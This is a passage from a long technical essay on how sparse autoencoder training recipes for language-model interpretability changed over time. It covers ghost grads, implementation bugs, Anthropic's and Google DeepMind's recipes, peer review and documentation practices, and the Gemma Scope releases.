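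The April recipe, by Conerly and colleagues, uses neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. They thought the most important change was to the penalty. Decoder vectors no longer need to have length one, and the penalty multiplies each feature's value by the length of its vector $W_{d,i}$:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert$$

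Doubling a decoder vector's length and halving its feature's value changes neither term of this loss, so an SAE gains nothing from the rescaling that the fixed length was meant to prevent. The bug that let Nanda's decoder vectors grow would have been harmless here. The recipe also raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training, which presumably lets features learn useful directions before the penalty can kill them.

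Conerly and colleagues also explained that they adopted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% across different values of λ, dictionary sizes and models, or if it simplified the recipe at about the same loss. They thus gave the kind of selection rule critics want, but didn't list the changes that failed. They admitted that they hadn't ablated every decision, and that they had worked on lowering the loss without addressing the problem that it isn't what they ultimately care about.

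They also warned readers about the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting accuracy against the number of features active at once. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features had cut the number of active features by 30% while changing the error by less than 1%.

### What outsiders did with ghost grads

Joseph Bloom adopted ghost grads within days of reading about them. On February 2, 2024, he released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and listed ghost grads first among the tricks that had helped. Training time had fallen from 20 hours to 3.

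Overnight, a reader found that Bloom's code mistakenly applied ReLU before the exponential. A dead feature's input to ReLU is negative, so ReLU turned it into zero and the exponential turned the zero into one. Small changes to the encoder weights didn't change the result, so the encoder still received no gradient and the term couldn't revive dead features.

Bloom had tried a smaller and shorter run because of ghost grads, but ablations showed that the SAEs were still good without them. The later layers had few dead features because Bloom had made the dictionaries smaller. The smaller dictionaries and shorter training also explain the speed-up. The 20-hour run trained about 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens, and the 3-hour run trained about 25,000 on 300 million. If training time is proportional to features times tokens, the second run should be 6.7 times faster, which matches the drop from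 20 hours to 3.

One of Bloom's other two tricks was to start the decoder's offset at the geometric median of the activations. Anthropic had recommended this in October 2023, and Bloom's group "simply hadn't implemented it". The group had missed this useful piece of the old recipe while adopting a new piece, which it then implemented incorrectly.

*A note on ghost grads*, an undated web page, describes a different mistake that its author had seen in a couple of independent programs. The output of the dead features is supposed to match the leftover error by itself, but these programs added the decoder's offset to it, which the main reconstruction already includes. Jermyn and Templeton had called their procedure "a little convoluted" and published it as a list of steps without code.

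Google DeepMind's team did the most thorough work. In its April 19 update, Senthooran Rajamanoharan reported that ghost grads kept features alive but typically gave worse SAEs than resampling. Rajamanoharan worked through the gradients and found a likely reason. The method scales the combined output of dead features to a fixed fraction of the leftover error, so the gradient each one receives is inversely proportional to the number of dead features. If only one feature is dead, its gradient is about 1,000 times as large as it would be if 1,000 were dead.

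Rajamanoharan's fix multiplied the extra loss by the fraction of dead features. This made ghost grads about as good as resampling on models from one layer up to 2.8 billion parameters. It also suggested why Anthropic's bug had helped. The bug treated every feature as dead at the start, which made each push small, and that would help only if the pushes had been too large. With the fix in place, the bug no longer helped.

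The team also found that training sometimes diverged when a supposedly dead feature fired strongly, because the exponential grew too large. Capping the exponential at one fixed this. In principle, the method made each training step 50% longer, but total training time rose by about 25% or less, because loading data took up much of it. The team saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

### Was the work wasted?

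Google DeepMind's team improved a method that Anthropic had already withdrawn, and then didn't use it. This looks like the clearest case of wasted work, although the team had read the withdrawal before publishing, since its post mentions Anthropic's latest view of beta1. The team still set beta1 to zero by default, because zero sometimes helped in its own runs and never hurt.

This was a sensible way to treat the March update. Anthropic had found that ghost grads stopped helping after it made certain other changes, which it hadn't specified. Google DeepMind's team hadn't knowingly made those changes, so it had to test whether ghost grads helped in its own setup. The team also tested two more of the February ideas. Loosening the limits on the length of decoder vectors made no difference, and removing the pre-encoder bias was neutral or slightly harmful.

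Researchers also kept using the idea behind ghost grads after Anthropic stopped recommending them. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described their AuxK loss as similar to ghost grads. It trains up to 512 dead features to reconstruct the leftover error, with a fixed weight of 1/32, and adds only about 10% to training compute. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses essentially the same loss under the name "Ghost Grad" and reports that the number of dead features rose significantly without it.

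Later tests suggest that an extra loss for dead features can matter a great deal. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a standard SAE trained without one on a 2-billion-parameter model ended with 54% to 69% of its features dead. Simon and colleagues found that the original ghost grads only partly help, on some models, with features that die during training, and don't help with features that are dead from the start. Anthropic's March note was therefore right about Anthropic's own setup, but a reader who concluded from it that extra losses for dead features don't work would have been wrong.

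Bloom lost perhaps a few days to the bug and the ablations, but the project produced a widely used set of SAEs. The developer of Neuronpedia, a public browser for SAE features, uploaded more than 3,000 features from each layer. Bloom thanked Anthropic's team for continually sharing its advice, and Google DeepMind called the updates "excellent". Neither complained that the advice kept changing.

These remarks are weak evidence, because both groups had good reasons to be polite to Anthropic. Someone who spent February failing to get ghost grads to work on a large model and then gave up also probably wouldn't have posted about it. Still, the losses people did record are small. Feature death was also becoming less urgent. Conmy wrote that spring that it no longer seemed to be a major issue, and had trained SAEs with 524,000 features, of which less than 5% were dead.

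### The January 2025 recipe

The April recipe lasted about nine months, until Conerly and colleagues published another in January 2025. The new one used JumpReLU, the rule with a learned threshold for each feature. They hoped it would be "a useful starting point for external groups". Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote it, had earlier replicated Sharkey's toy results as an outsider.

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
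|---|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Penalty on active features | Proportional to their size | Tanh, which levels off |
| Extra loss for inactive features | None | A small one |
| Suggested λ | 5 | "Around 10", then 20 |
| Rise of λ from zero | Over the first 5% of training | Over the whole run |
| Starting length of decoder vectors | 0.05 to 1, usually 0.1 | About 0.58, after a correction |
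| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Published results | Nine runs on small models | None |

Almost every number changed, and most of them can't be carried over from one recipe to the other. For example, a λ of 5 has a different effect when the penalty levels off. The extra loss also partly returns to the aim of ghost grads, since it gives inactive features a signal to become active. The team needed no such term in April 2024, but in January 2025 it called the new one "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

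The correction concerns the decoder's starting weights. The page first told readers to draw each weight at random between −1/n and 1/n, where n is the width of the activations. It now gives −1/√n to 1/√n. For n = 4,096, the first range is ±0.00024 and the second is ±0.0156, so the published range was 64 times too small. Weights drawn evenly between −a and a have a typical size of a/√3, so a decoder vector with n of them has a typical length of

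$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{3}} \times \sqrt{n} = a\sqrt{\frac{n}{3}}$$

This is about 0.009 with the wrong range and 0.58 with the right one. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder starts as a scaled copy of the decoder, so the wrong range would also have made the encoder's weights 64 times too small.

Someone who copied the wrong range might not have noticed, because the number of active features would have looked normal. The recipe uses some data to set each feature's encoder offset so that the feature fires at a given rate, and this works with weights of any size. A reader could have caught the mistake by checking the April recipe, because a length of 0.009 is far below the range given there.

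The damage may have been slight. At the default learning rate, Adam can move a weight by roughly 0.0002 in one step, so a weight could cross the gap in under 100 steps if its gradient kept the same sign. Anthropic's correction is undated and doesn't compare the two versions, so readers who trained an SAE from the page in early 2025 can't tell from it which version they used or whether to retrain.

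The page contains other slips and ambiguities:

- The decoder has to turn m feature values into o outputs, so its weights need o rows and m columns. The page gives the shape as n × o. In most cases a program with that shape would stop with an error at once, so this slip costs a minute where the wrong range could cost a training run.
- The page suggests a λ of around 10 and, a few paragraphs later, a default of 20. Because λ rises steadily from zero to its final value, a final value of 20 averages 10 over the run. That might be how both numbers came about, but the authors don't explain.
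- The thresholds start at 0.1, but the page defines this number as the logarithm of the threshold. Read literally, it puts the threshold at about 1.1, which is 11 times higher than a hurried reader would set it.
- The formula for the extra loss uses a feature's value after the threshold, which is zero for every inactive feature. As printed, the loss can lower an inactive feature's threshold but can't move its encoder weights. The authors call it the "pre-act loss", so they probably meant the value before the threshold. Bloom's bug had confused the same two quantities.

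A few lines of code would have settled all four, and a colleague who tried to build the SAE from the text alone would probably have found most of them.

### The return of the tanh penalty

The new penalty on active features followed earlier work on shrinkage, a side effect of the λ penalty that makes active features weaker than they should be as well as rarer. In February 2024, Jermyn and three colleagues described an attempt to avoid shrinkage with the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. With tanh, the penalty still discourages features from being barely active but hardly increases when a strongly active feature gets stronger.

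SAEs trained with the tanh penalty did better on the usual measures, often by a wide margin, preserving more of the model's performance at the same number of active features. But their features were much harder to interpret because many more of them fired very often, some on over 10% of inputs. The team varied both of the penalty's parameters widely and tried small changes to the architecture, but couldn't fix the problem. It concluded that "the specific tanh approach no longer seems promising".

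Eleven months later, tanh was the sparsity penalty in the team's standard recipe, and Jermyn and Templeton were among the authors of both notes. The 2025 version is

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(4 f_i \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert\right)$$

For a feature with an effective strength of 0.5, tanh is 0.96, and at a strength of 1 it is 0.999, so the penalty is close to a simple count of active features. The difference from before was the activation function. ReLU lets a feature stay slightly active on a great many inputs, while JumpReLU cuts off everything below the feature's threshold. This may be why features that fire too often were no longer a problem, but the team didn't mention the earlier failure in the new recipe or explain what had solved it.

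Jermyn's group was careful to reject only "the specific tanh approach" and to say that some modified penalty might still work. Even so, a student who read the February note would reasonably have ruled out tanh. The note was useful because it described the symptom, so anyone who tried tanh again would know to check how often features fire. A table of parameter values would have added little, because the version that eventually worked needed a different architecture.

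### The recipe that people ignored

Unlike ghost grads, the January 2025 recipe seems to have been tried by hardly anyone at first. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post from later that year, the recipe came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification, and "the community basically shrugged and ignored it".

The post accompanies *Sparse but Wrong* (August 2025), for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted to compare JumpReLU with BatchTopK. Most people used BatchTopK because it was easier to train. Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method needed about 2 billion tokens, and for roughly the first billion it looked broken because changing the sparsity setting seemed to have no effect. Anthropic's version responded to the setting at once and needed far less data.

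Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also got the revised version to work on toy models, which they had never managed with the original. They built a toy model with 50 known features, 11 of them active at a time on average. Over a wide range of λ, the SAE settled near 11 active features by itself. The number matters because they found that an SAE forced to use too few features mixes related ones together, and that this can improve its reconstruction score. In one test, an SAE limited to 5 active features had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features under the same limit.

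Outsiders therefore made little use, for about seven months, of a method that would have made JumpReLU practical for them. The ghost grads episode is not known to have caused a delay that long. Readers held back because they had no evidence that the new recipe was worth an afternoon's work, and frequent revision had little to do with it. One plot like the toy-model result would probably have persuaded some of them, and Anthropic's team must have had some results, since it had switched to the method.

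### Corrections and the copies they don't reach

As well as publishing new notes, Anthropic added a line to its January and February 2024 notes saying that the team's views have changed and linking to the March update. Readers of the ghost grads note now see this line before the method. But the team only says in the March update that better changes are coming, and the note doesn't link to the April recipe, so readers have to find it themselves.

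Copies of the advice elsewhere don't get such a line. The download page for Bloom's SAEs, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still describes them as using ghost gradients to avoid dead neurons and doesn't mention the bug. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* listed ghost gradients among the techniques that had "proven effective" and credited them to *Scaling Monosemanticity*. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* refers readers to the April recipe, which doesn't use ghost gradients, and a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find the method or learn that it had been withdrawn.

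Because there is no numbered version to cite, people also put together their own recipes. Stevens's guide from November 2025 scales the activations as in the April 2024 recipe, holds decoder vectors at length one as in the 2023 article, and takes its starting values from a later note. This combination may work well, but Anthropic never published results for it. Stevens also found "no clear consensus" on Adam's beta settings, more than a year and a half after Anthropic had recommended zero, withdrawn the advice and gone back to 0.9.

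Open libraries let outsiders use some of the corrections without reading the updates. SAELens, a training library that Bloom helped create, removed ghost grads in its sixth major version, along with several other old options that its maintainers thought were confusing new users. It also made the April 2024 starting values for the decoder permanent and always scales the penalty by the length of the decoder vectors.

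The same cleanup removed the option to start the decoder's offset at the geometric median, so the offset now always starts at zero. Someone working on a model where Simon and colleagues found that centering matters would have to put the option back.

### What one paper in mid-2024 would have told outsiders

If Anthropic had published nothing about training between October 2023 and *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, and had put the April recipe in that paper's appendix, outsiders would have received a coherent recipe about a month later than they did. They might never have heard of ghost grads, which the team had stopped using. That would have saved Bloom from dealing with the buggy implementation and Rajamanoharan from running a set of experiments.

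Gao and colleagues at OpenAI would have lost something, though, because with only a few days' notice they could hardly have used the April changes in the comparison runs for their June paper. They might have thought of AuxK anyway, but they clearly knew about the January note on ghost grads, a method that a paper written in May would probably have left out.

The April recipe worked well for later users, whether they got it from the April web note or the May paper. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes using it to train a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once. The crosscoder preserved about 95% of both models' performance, measured against a baseline of deleting the activations.

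*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a review from May 2024, gives some idea of how a formal paper could present these revisions. Its appendix on training SAEs describes resampling, then ghost grads, and adds that recent results had found ghost grads suboptimal. It reports that setting beta1 to zero reduces the number of dead features in larger SAEs, but that Anthropic's then-newest recipe uses 0.9. It also notes that decoder vectors should have length one, but that newer SAEs leave the length free.

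The review was accurate and came out within weeks of the April recipe, but a newcomer still had to choose between beta1 values of zero and 0.9. Anthropic had never published the experiments behind the change, so the reviewers had only its recommendations to work from, and nobody outside the company could say which value suited which setup. If Anthropic had written one paper instead of four updates, readers would not have seen the contradiction, but they would have known no more about when beta1 matters.

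## Have peer-reviewed papers documented and tested training better?

No journal or conference reviewed Anthropic's training advice. Other groups presented similar work at conferences, so we can check whether their papers gave readers more information. Cunningham and colleagues presented their 2023 preprint at the ICLR conference in 2024. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced a new kind of SAE at NeurIPS in December 2024. Some of these researchers had also posted informal notes on training, and comparing the notes with the paper helps separate the effect of the venue from the researchers' own habits.

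### Three training appendices

The training appendix in the 2023 preprint has two paragraphs and two plots. It gives the learning rate, the amount of data and the running time, which was under an hour on one GPU. Although its title includes "hyperparameter selection", it doesn't explain why the team chose a sparsity coefficient of 0.00086 for its main results. It also omits the batch size, which a reader would have to look for in the code that Cunningham and colleagues linked.

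They reported that many features died when they trained on the activations inside a layer, the kind Anthropic studied. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder kept more features alive, but the team was still working on a full solution. Within weeks, Anthropic's October article, by Bricken and colleagues, offered resampling as a solution. Its appendix was much longer and gave a reason for each choice, but it left out the final learning rate and the code.

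The NeurIPS paper deals with shrinkage, the tendency of the λ penalty to make active features too weak. A gated SAE computes two things for each feature, a gate π that decides whether the feature is active and a separate estimate of its strength:

$$\pi = W_g(x - b_d) + b_g, \qquad f = \mathbf{1}[\pi > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(W_m(x - b_d) + b_m)$$

The term 1[π > 0] equals one when the gate is open and zero when closed. The penalty applies only to positive gate values, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. But a step from zero to one has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error couldn't train the gate. The team therefore added a loss term that trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the input by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

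Each training step needs up to 50% more computing than a standard SAE of the same size, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair. In many parts of the models they tested, gated SAEs preserved performance equally well with half as many active features. They then changed parts of the method one at a time on the one-layer model that Nanda had used for his replication:

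- Letting the extra loss term change the decoder made the results worse.
- Removing the parameter that rescales each feature's strength made them slightly worse.
- Giving the gate and the strength estimate completely separate weights brought no improvement.

In another test, they froze a standard SAE's directions and learned only a correction to the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the gain must have come from better directions. Bricken and colleagues had published nothing this systematic about their own changes.

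The ablations cover only the paper's new components, though. The rest of the training method came largely from posts. It used resampling from the October 2023 article, a beta1 of zero from Anthropic's February 2024 update, and a gradual increase in the learning rate after each resampling, as Conmy had done. The paper calls the beta1 setting a slight improvement but doesn't plot the effect of any of the three. Anthropic had stopped using resampling and a beta1 of zero by April 2024, eight months before the conference.

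| | 2023 preprint | October 2023 web article | NeurIPS 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Not in the text | 0.0003 for gated SAEs, up to 0.001 for standard ones |
| Batch size | Not in the appendix | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Activations used | 5 to 50 million, one to three passes | 8 billion, no repeats | About 1.2 to 1.6 billion |
| Sparsity coefficient | Values for the main dictionaries | In a linked table | Tables of runs on the two larger models |
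| Search | Plots of the sparsity trade-off | Partial, in prose | Mentions a learning-rate sweep without its range |
| Ablations | Remarks on shared and separate weights | Intuition and anecdotes | Of the new parts only |
| Code | Public | None | Pseudocode |

The NeurIPS paper has the most complete list of final settings but gives little detail about how the team found them. The team tuned the learning rate for the standard SAE on the one-layer model, then used the same value for all the gated SAEs, which if anything favors the standard method. The team estimates that preliminary experiments took twice as much computing as those in the paper, which means two thirds of the total went into runs the paper barely describes.

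One footnote in the paper's appendix improves on an earlier forum post. In 2023, Conmy found that SAEs did better without shuffling the buffer of activations. The paper reports that shuffling was important on a larger model, with passages of 2,048 tokens instead of 128. Longer passages presumably put more closely related activations into the same batch. Anyone who had stopped shuffling because of the post needed this correction, but the footnote is about as easy to miss as a comment below a post.

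### What the NeurIPS checklist lets authors leave out

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist of about 15 questions, answering each with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. The five that matter most for training ask whether the paper contains enough information to reproduce the main results, whether the code and data are open, whether the paper gives all the settings and how the authors chose them, and whether it reports error bars and how much computing the work took. The guidelines also say authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more computing than the paper reports.

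Authors can answer no and still have their paper accepted. Under the guidelines, reviewers can't reject a paper "simply for not including code, unless this is central to the contribution". Rajamanoharan and colleagues answered no on code. They said they couldn't release it, and pointed to their pseudocode and to public training libraries. They also answered no on error bars for their main comparisons because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

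A paper can also answer yes and still leave out some settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 preprint, says it specifies the settings "for all experiments", and it does list them for its language-model experiments. But for an experiment on synthetic data, in which three of four kinds of SAE failed, it omits the learning rate and the amount of training data, although it gives the dictionary size and the number of active features. A reader can't tell whether those SAEs failed because of their design or poor tuning.

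The answers aren't comparable between papers either. To the question about computing, *Sanity Checks* answers yes because it names the GPU and says that each model took about 12 hours, though it doesn't mention preliminary runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, also list their hardware and some running times but answer no, apparently because they read the question more strictly. They also released their code, trained SAEs and training configurations, so counting yes answers is a poor way to judge which paper is easier to check.

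The checklist probably helped somewhat in the NeurIPS paper. Its answer on computing refers to the paragraph with the estimate for preliminary experiments, and neither 2023 appendix includes such an estimate. However, none of the checklist's questions cover rejected settings. The closest is a parenthetical about how the authors chose their hyperparameters, which "we swept the learning rate" seems to satisfy.

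### Errors that survived review

Reviewers can catch mistakes before a paper reaches most readers, but several got through in the NeurIPS paper:

- The training appendix swaps the two dictionary sizes. It gives standard SAEs 131,072 features and gated ones 196,608, while the main text makes the standard ones larger and a results table lists gated ones with 131,072.
- The main text says that gated SAEs did better everywhere the team tested them, but an appendix mentions an exception on Gemma-7B.
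- The same confidence interval is a 95% interval in a caption and a 90% interval in the text.
- The paper says that Bricken and colleagues trained on 20 billion tokens. Their article says about 8 billion.

The first slip is the most serious for replication, because anyone who followed the appendix would give the gated SAE the advantage that the team meant to give the standard one. None of these slips overturns the main result, and they resemble the ones in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe.

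A reader caught another error before the final version. The team measured shrinkage with a ratio γ, which is 1 when reconstructions have the right overall size and lower when they are too small:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

According to the acknowledgments, Samuel Marks found a mistake in the derivation of this measure in an earlier version. The acknowledgments also mention valuable feedback from the anonymous reviewers but don't describe it. This makes the comparison with posts unfair to reviewers, because errors they catch often leave no public trace, while a correction below a forum post stays visible. The NeurIPS paper shows that review doesn't catch everything, but we can't tell from it how much review improved the paper.

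Reviewers are also poorly placed to notice when two papers disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with an example about small networks that learned group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements, such as performing one rotation after another. Two papers, published at the ICML conference in 2023 and 2024, reached contradictory conclusions about how such networks work. A third paper put both accounts into a common framework and found that each was partly right, but that the two teams' experimental methods had made their results impossible to compare directly.

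A reviewer judges whether one paper's evidence supports its claims, and both papers could pass that test. Finding out why they disagreed took a new research project. The networks were unrelated to SAEs, so we can't infer from this case how often advice on training SAEs conflicts in the same way. But peer review would be no better at settling those conflicts.

Sometimes the problem is a standard measurement that everyone accepts. Delisle and Tan studied models in which one direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations. If that direction's share is w, and an SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

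$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1 - w}$$

At w = 0.999, the error on the rest is about 1,000 times as large as the reported error. On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the rest unexplained. A reviewer who saw only the 99.96% figure would have little reason to complain. The same could happen with a web article, since Anthropic's team and the conference authors used many of the same measures.

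### Random models and random dictionaries

One way to test a measurement is to apply it to something that shouldn't pass. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods, but all of these came from trained models. Bricken and colleagues also used a randomized transformer, which Adly Templeton made by shuffling the weights of the real one. Its features got a higher median score than the real transformer's.

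This was an important warning about automated scores, but it took up little space in a web article that no conference had reviewed. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison extended the test to larger models and more measures in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and found a similar result. They cite the October 2023 article in their opening sentence.

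In the Twitter argument that followed, Farnik welcomed the discussion and called another researcher's interpretation "likely true". The disagreement was mainly about what the result meant, and it continued in later papers. *Sanity Checks* lists the result as a limitation of SAEs, under spurious features. Bricken and colleagues had drawn a narrower conclusion from their own control, attributing the high scores to single-token features.

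The narrower reading seems more plausible to me for the automated scores. A random transformer still passes on information about the words in its input, so an SAE can find features for individual words even though the model has learned nothing. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such scores to choose a training recipe, but it doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

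*Sanity Checks* also uses random controls, but puts the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. First, it tests SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%.

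The second part trains SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a public language model, and compares them with three restricted versions. One keeps the decoder's random starting directions, and another keeps the encoder's. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or higher. A revised version of the preprint gives these results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs:

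| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The abstract's claim that the restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones is too strong. Across all the models and designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. The detection and editing comparisons showed no significant difference in 19 of 60 cases, which is nearly a third, not roughly a quarter as the text states. With only three runs each, the lack of a significant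 difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, too. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction at a right angle to r. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random r is almost at a right angle to any particular true feature. Training can therefore point u at that feature and give d a similarity of about 0.6 with it, when two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The preprint calculates that the chance of a random starting direction being close enough to reach a given feature is practically zero. This is correct for reaching it exactly, but a direction that is partly learned could still do much of the work.

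The completely frozen versions are the better test, and they support a more modest conclusion. An SAE with random decoder directions can detect concepts almost as well as a trained one, so concept detection is a poor measure of whether training found the right directions. Training does clearly improve reconstruction and editing in this comparison. *Sanity Checks* describes its findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs, and recommends that anyone proposing a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it. It would be useful for conference reviewers to request this.

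The best-known negative result about SAEs from a large lab also appeared informally, in a March 2025 LessWrong post by Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Nanda and four others at Google DeepMind. They reported poor results on practical tasks and announced that their team was giving SAE research a lower priority. *Sanity Checks* cites the post beside *AxBench*, a paper from the ICML conference that July, which found that even simple methods beat SAEs at steering language models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote an ICML paper that year on whether SAEs were useful for detecting concepts. Conferences were therefore willing to publish critical results. But it would have been harder to fit a major team's change of direction into a conference paper, and a student choosing a project would want to know about that quickly.

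### Waiting for a conference, and the new limit on preprints

Google DeepMind's team released the gated SAE preprint in April 2024 and presented the work at a conference that December. In between, the team published a preprint on JumpReLU SAEs, which the conference version of the gated SAE paper cites as later work. Cunningham and colleagues also presented their work about eight months after their preprint, and Gao and colleagues about ten months after theirs. Anthropic changed its recommended method several times in less time than that.

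Preprints remove most of this delay for readers, but they have become a little harder to post. In October 2026, arXiv, the main preprint server in the field, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap response to AI and complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope".

The limit will hardly affect a large lab's major papers, because different coauthors can submit them. It matters more for someone working alone who wants to release small results separately. It would also make arXiv poorly suited to something like *Circuits Updates*, where one month's page can contain several short notes, many of them deliberately narrow. Such notes will probably stay on websites and forums, whatever their authors think of peer review.

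### Which differences come from the venue

In these cases, whether researchers released code didn't depend on where they published. Cunningham and colleagues linked to their code in a preprint before a conference had accepted the work, while Google DeepMind's team passed peer review without releasing any. Anthropic released none with its web article. Gao and colleagues published code and the fullest tuning record of the group months before their conference. Employers' policies and researchers' habits seem to matter more than peer review.

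The venue probably matters more for how authors test a claim than for how they document training. In April 2024, the same Google DeepMind team published a progress update and the gated SAE paper. The update collected work that wasn't ready for a paper. The gated SAE paper compares methods at equal compute, has a limitations section, and includes a study in which raters judged 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from.

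Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a p-value of 0.06, so the team claimed only that the two kinds of feature were similarly interpretable. The raters were all authors or colleagues, but hiding the source of each feature made it harder for them to favor their own method. A forum post could include a study like this, and Anthropic's article did include a blind test by one author. But few people would organize 12 sets of ratings for a post they expected to replace in a few months.

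The preprint came out in April, before the reviews were written, so the expectation of review may have shaped these tests more than the reviews did. If so, NeurIPS could get more tuning histories by adding a line to its checklist requesting the number of runs, the ranges searched and the rule for choosing the winner. Google DeepMind's team could have provided at least part of this from the logs of its preliminary experiments.

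## Can shared code and trained weights replace a methods section?

Google DeepMind's team didn't release the code for its gated SAEs, but later in 2024 it released a large collection of trained SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) hoped the release would spare other researchers from "having to train their own models again and again". If it did, most newcomers wouldn't need training instructions, let alone a history of how the training was tuned.

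### Gemma Scope

The release covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

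Training just one of these SAEs is easier and would take about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. That estimate is for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on 8 billion vectors, based on a measured 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 vectors. Storage is the bigger obstacle for a student, because 8 billion vectors from one place in the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 tebibytes.

Lieberum and colleagues also described their training more fully than most SAE researchers. They gave the learning rate (0.00007), the optimizer settings, the starting values and the passage length. They stated that they reset the decoder vectors to length one after every update and also removed the part of the gradient that would change their length, which clarified the point that had caused Nanda trouble.

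They explained what goes wrong when one setting is above or below the recommended value. Like the gate in a gated SAE, a JumpReLU threshold has no useful gradient, so training relies on an estimate smoothed over a small width ε. If ε is too large, the SAE reconstructs its inputs less well. If ε is too small, the estimate is so noisy that the thresholds don't train and the SAE isn't sparse. The team swept ε across several layers and chose 0.001. It didn't list the values it tried, but a reader whose SAE won't become sparse at least knows to try a larger ε.

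Nobody outside Google could rebuild these exact SAEs, because Lieberum and colleagues describe the training text only as coming from the same distribution as the pretraining data for the first Gemma models. Even with that text, repeating a run would be difficult. Several training jobs read activations from a shared server, and a job that fell behind could go back for the batches it had missed. Different SAEs therefore saw somewhat different data in different orders, which the team thought the extra speed justified.

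Someone who had only the weights also couldn't tell that training had involved two particular steps. The team rescaled the activations and subtracted a pre-encoder bias during training, then folded both steps into the weights afterwards so that users wouldn't have to apply them.

### A larger release with a shorter account of training

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the collection to five sizes of Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. They added transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and dictionaries that span several layers. They discuss training in detail only where it differs from the first release, so a reader needs both reports, and they leave some of the differences incomplete:

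- They added a penalty on features that fire very often. An "aggressive" version eliminated every feature that fired more than 10% of the time, but they don't give the penalty's weight.
- They used Matryoshka training, in which smaller groups of features nested inside the dictionary also have to reconstruct the input. They don't give the sizes of the groups.
- In an appendix, they write that they typically train multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and then convert them to JumpReLU. The same appendix introduces BatchTopK as an experiment and adds that the release contains only JumpReLU SAEs. The weights can't settle which rule they used in training, because a converted dictionary has the same form as one trained with JumpReLU.

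The new sparsity penalty also seems to contain a slip. It pushes the number of active features, n, toward a target n*:

$$\lambda \, \frac{2}{n^*}\,(n - n^*)^2$$

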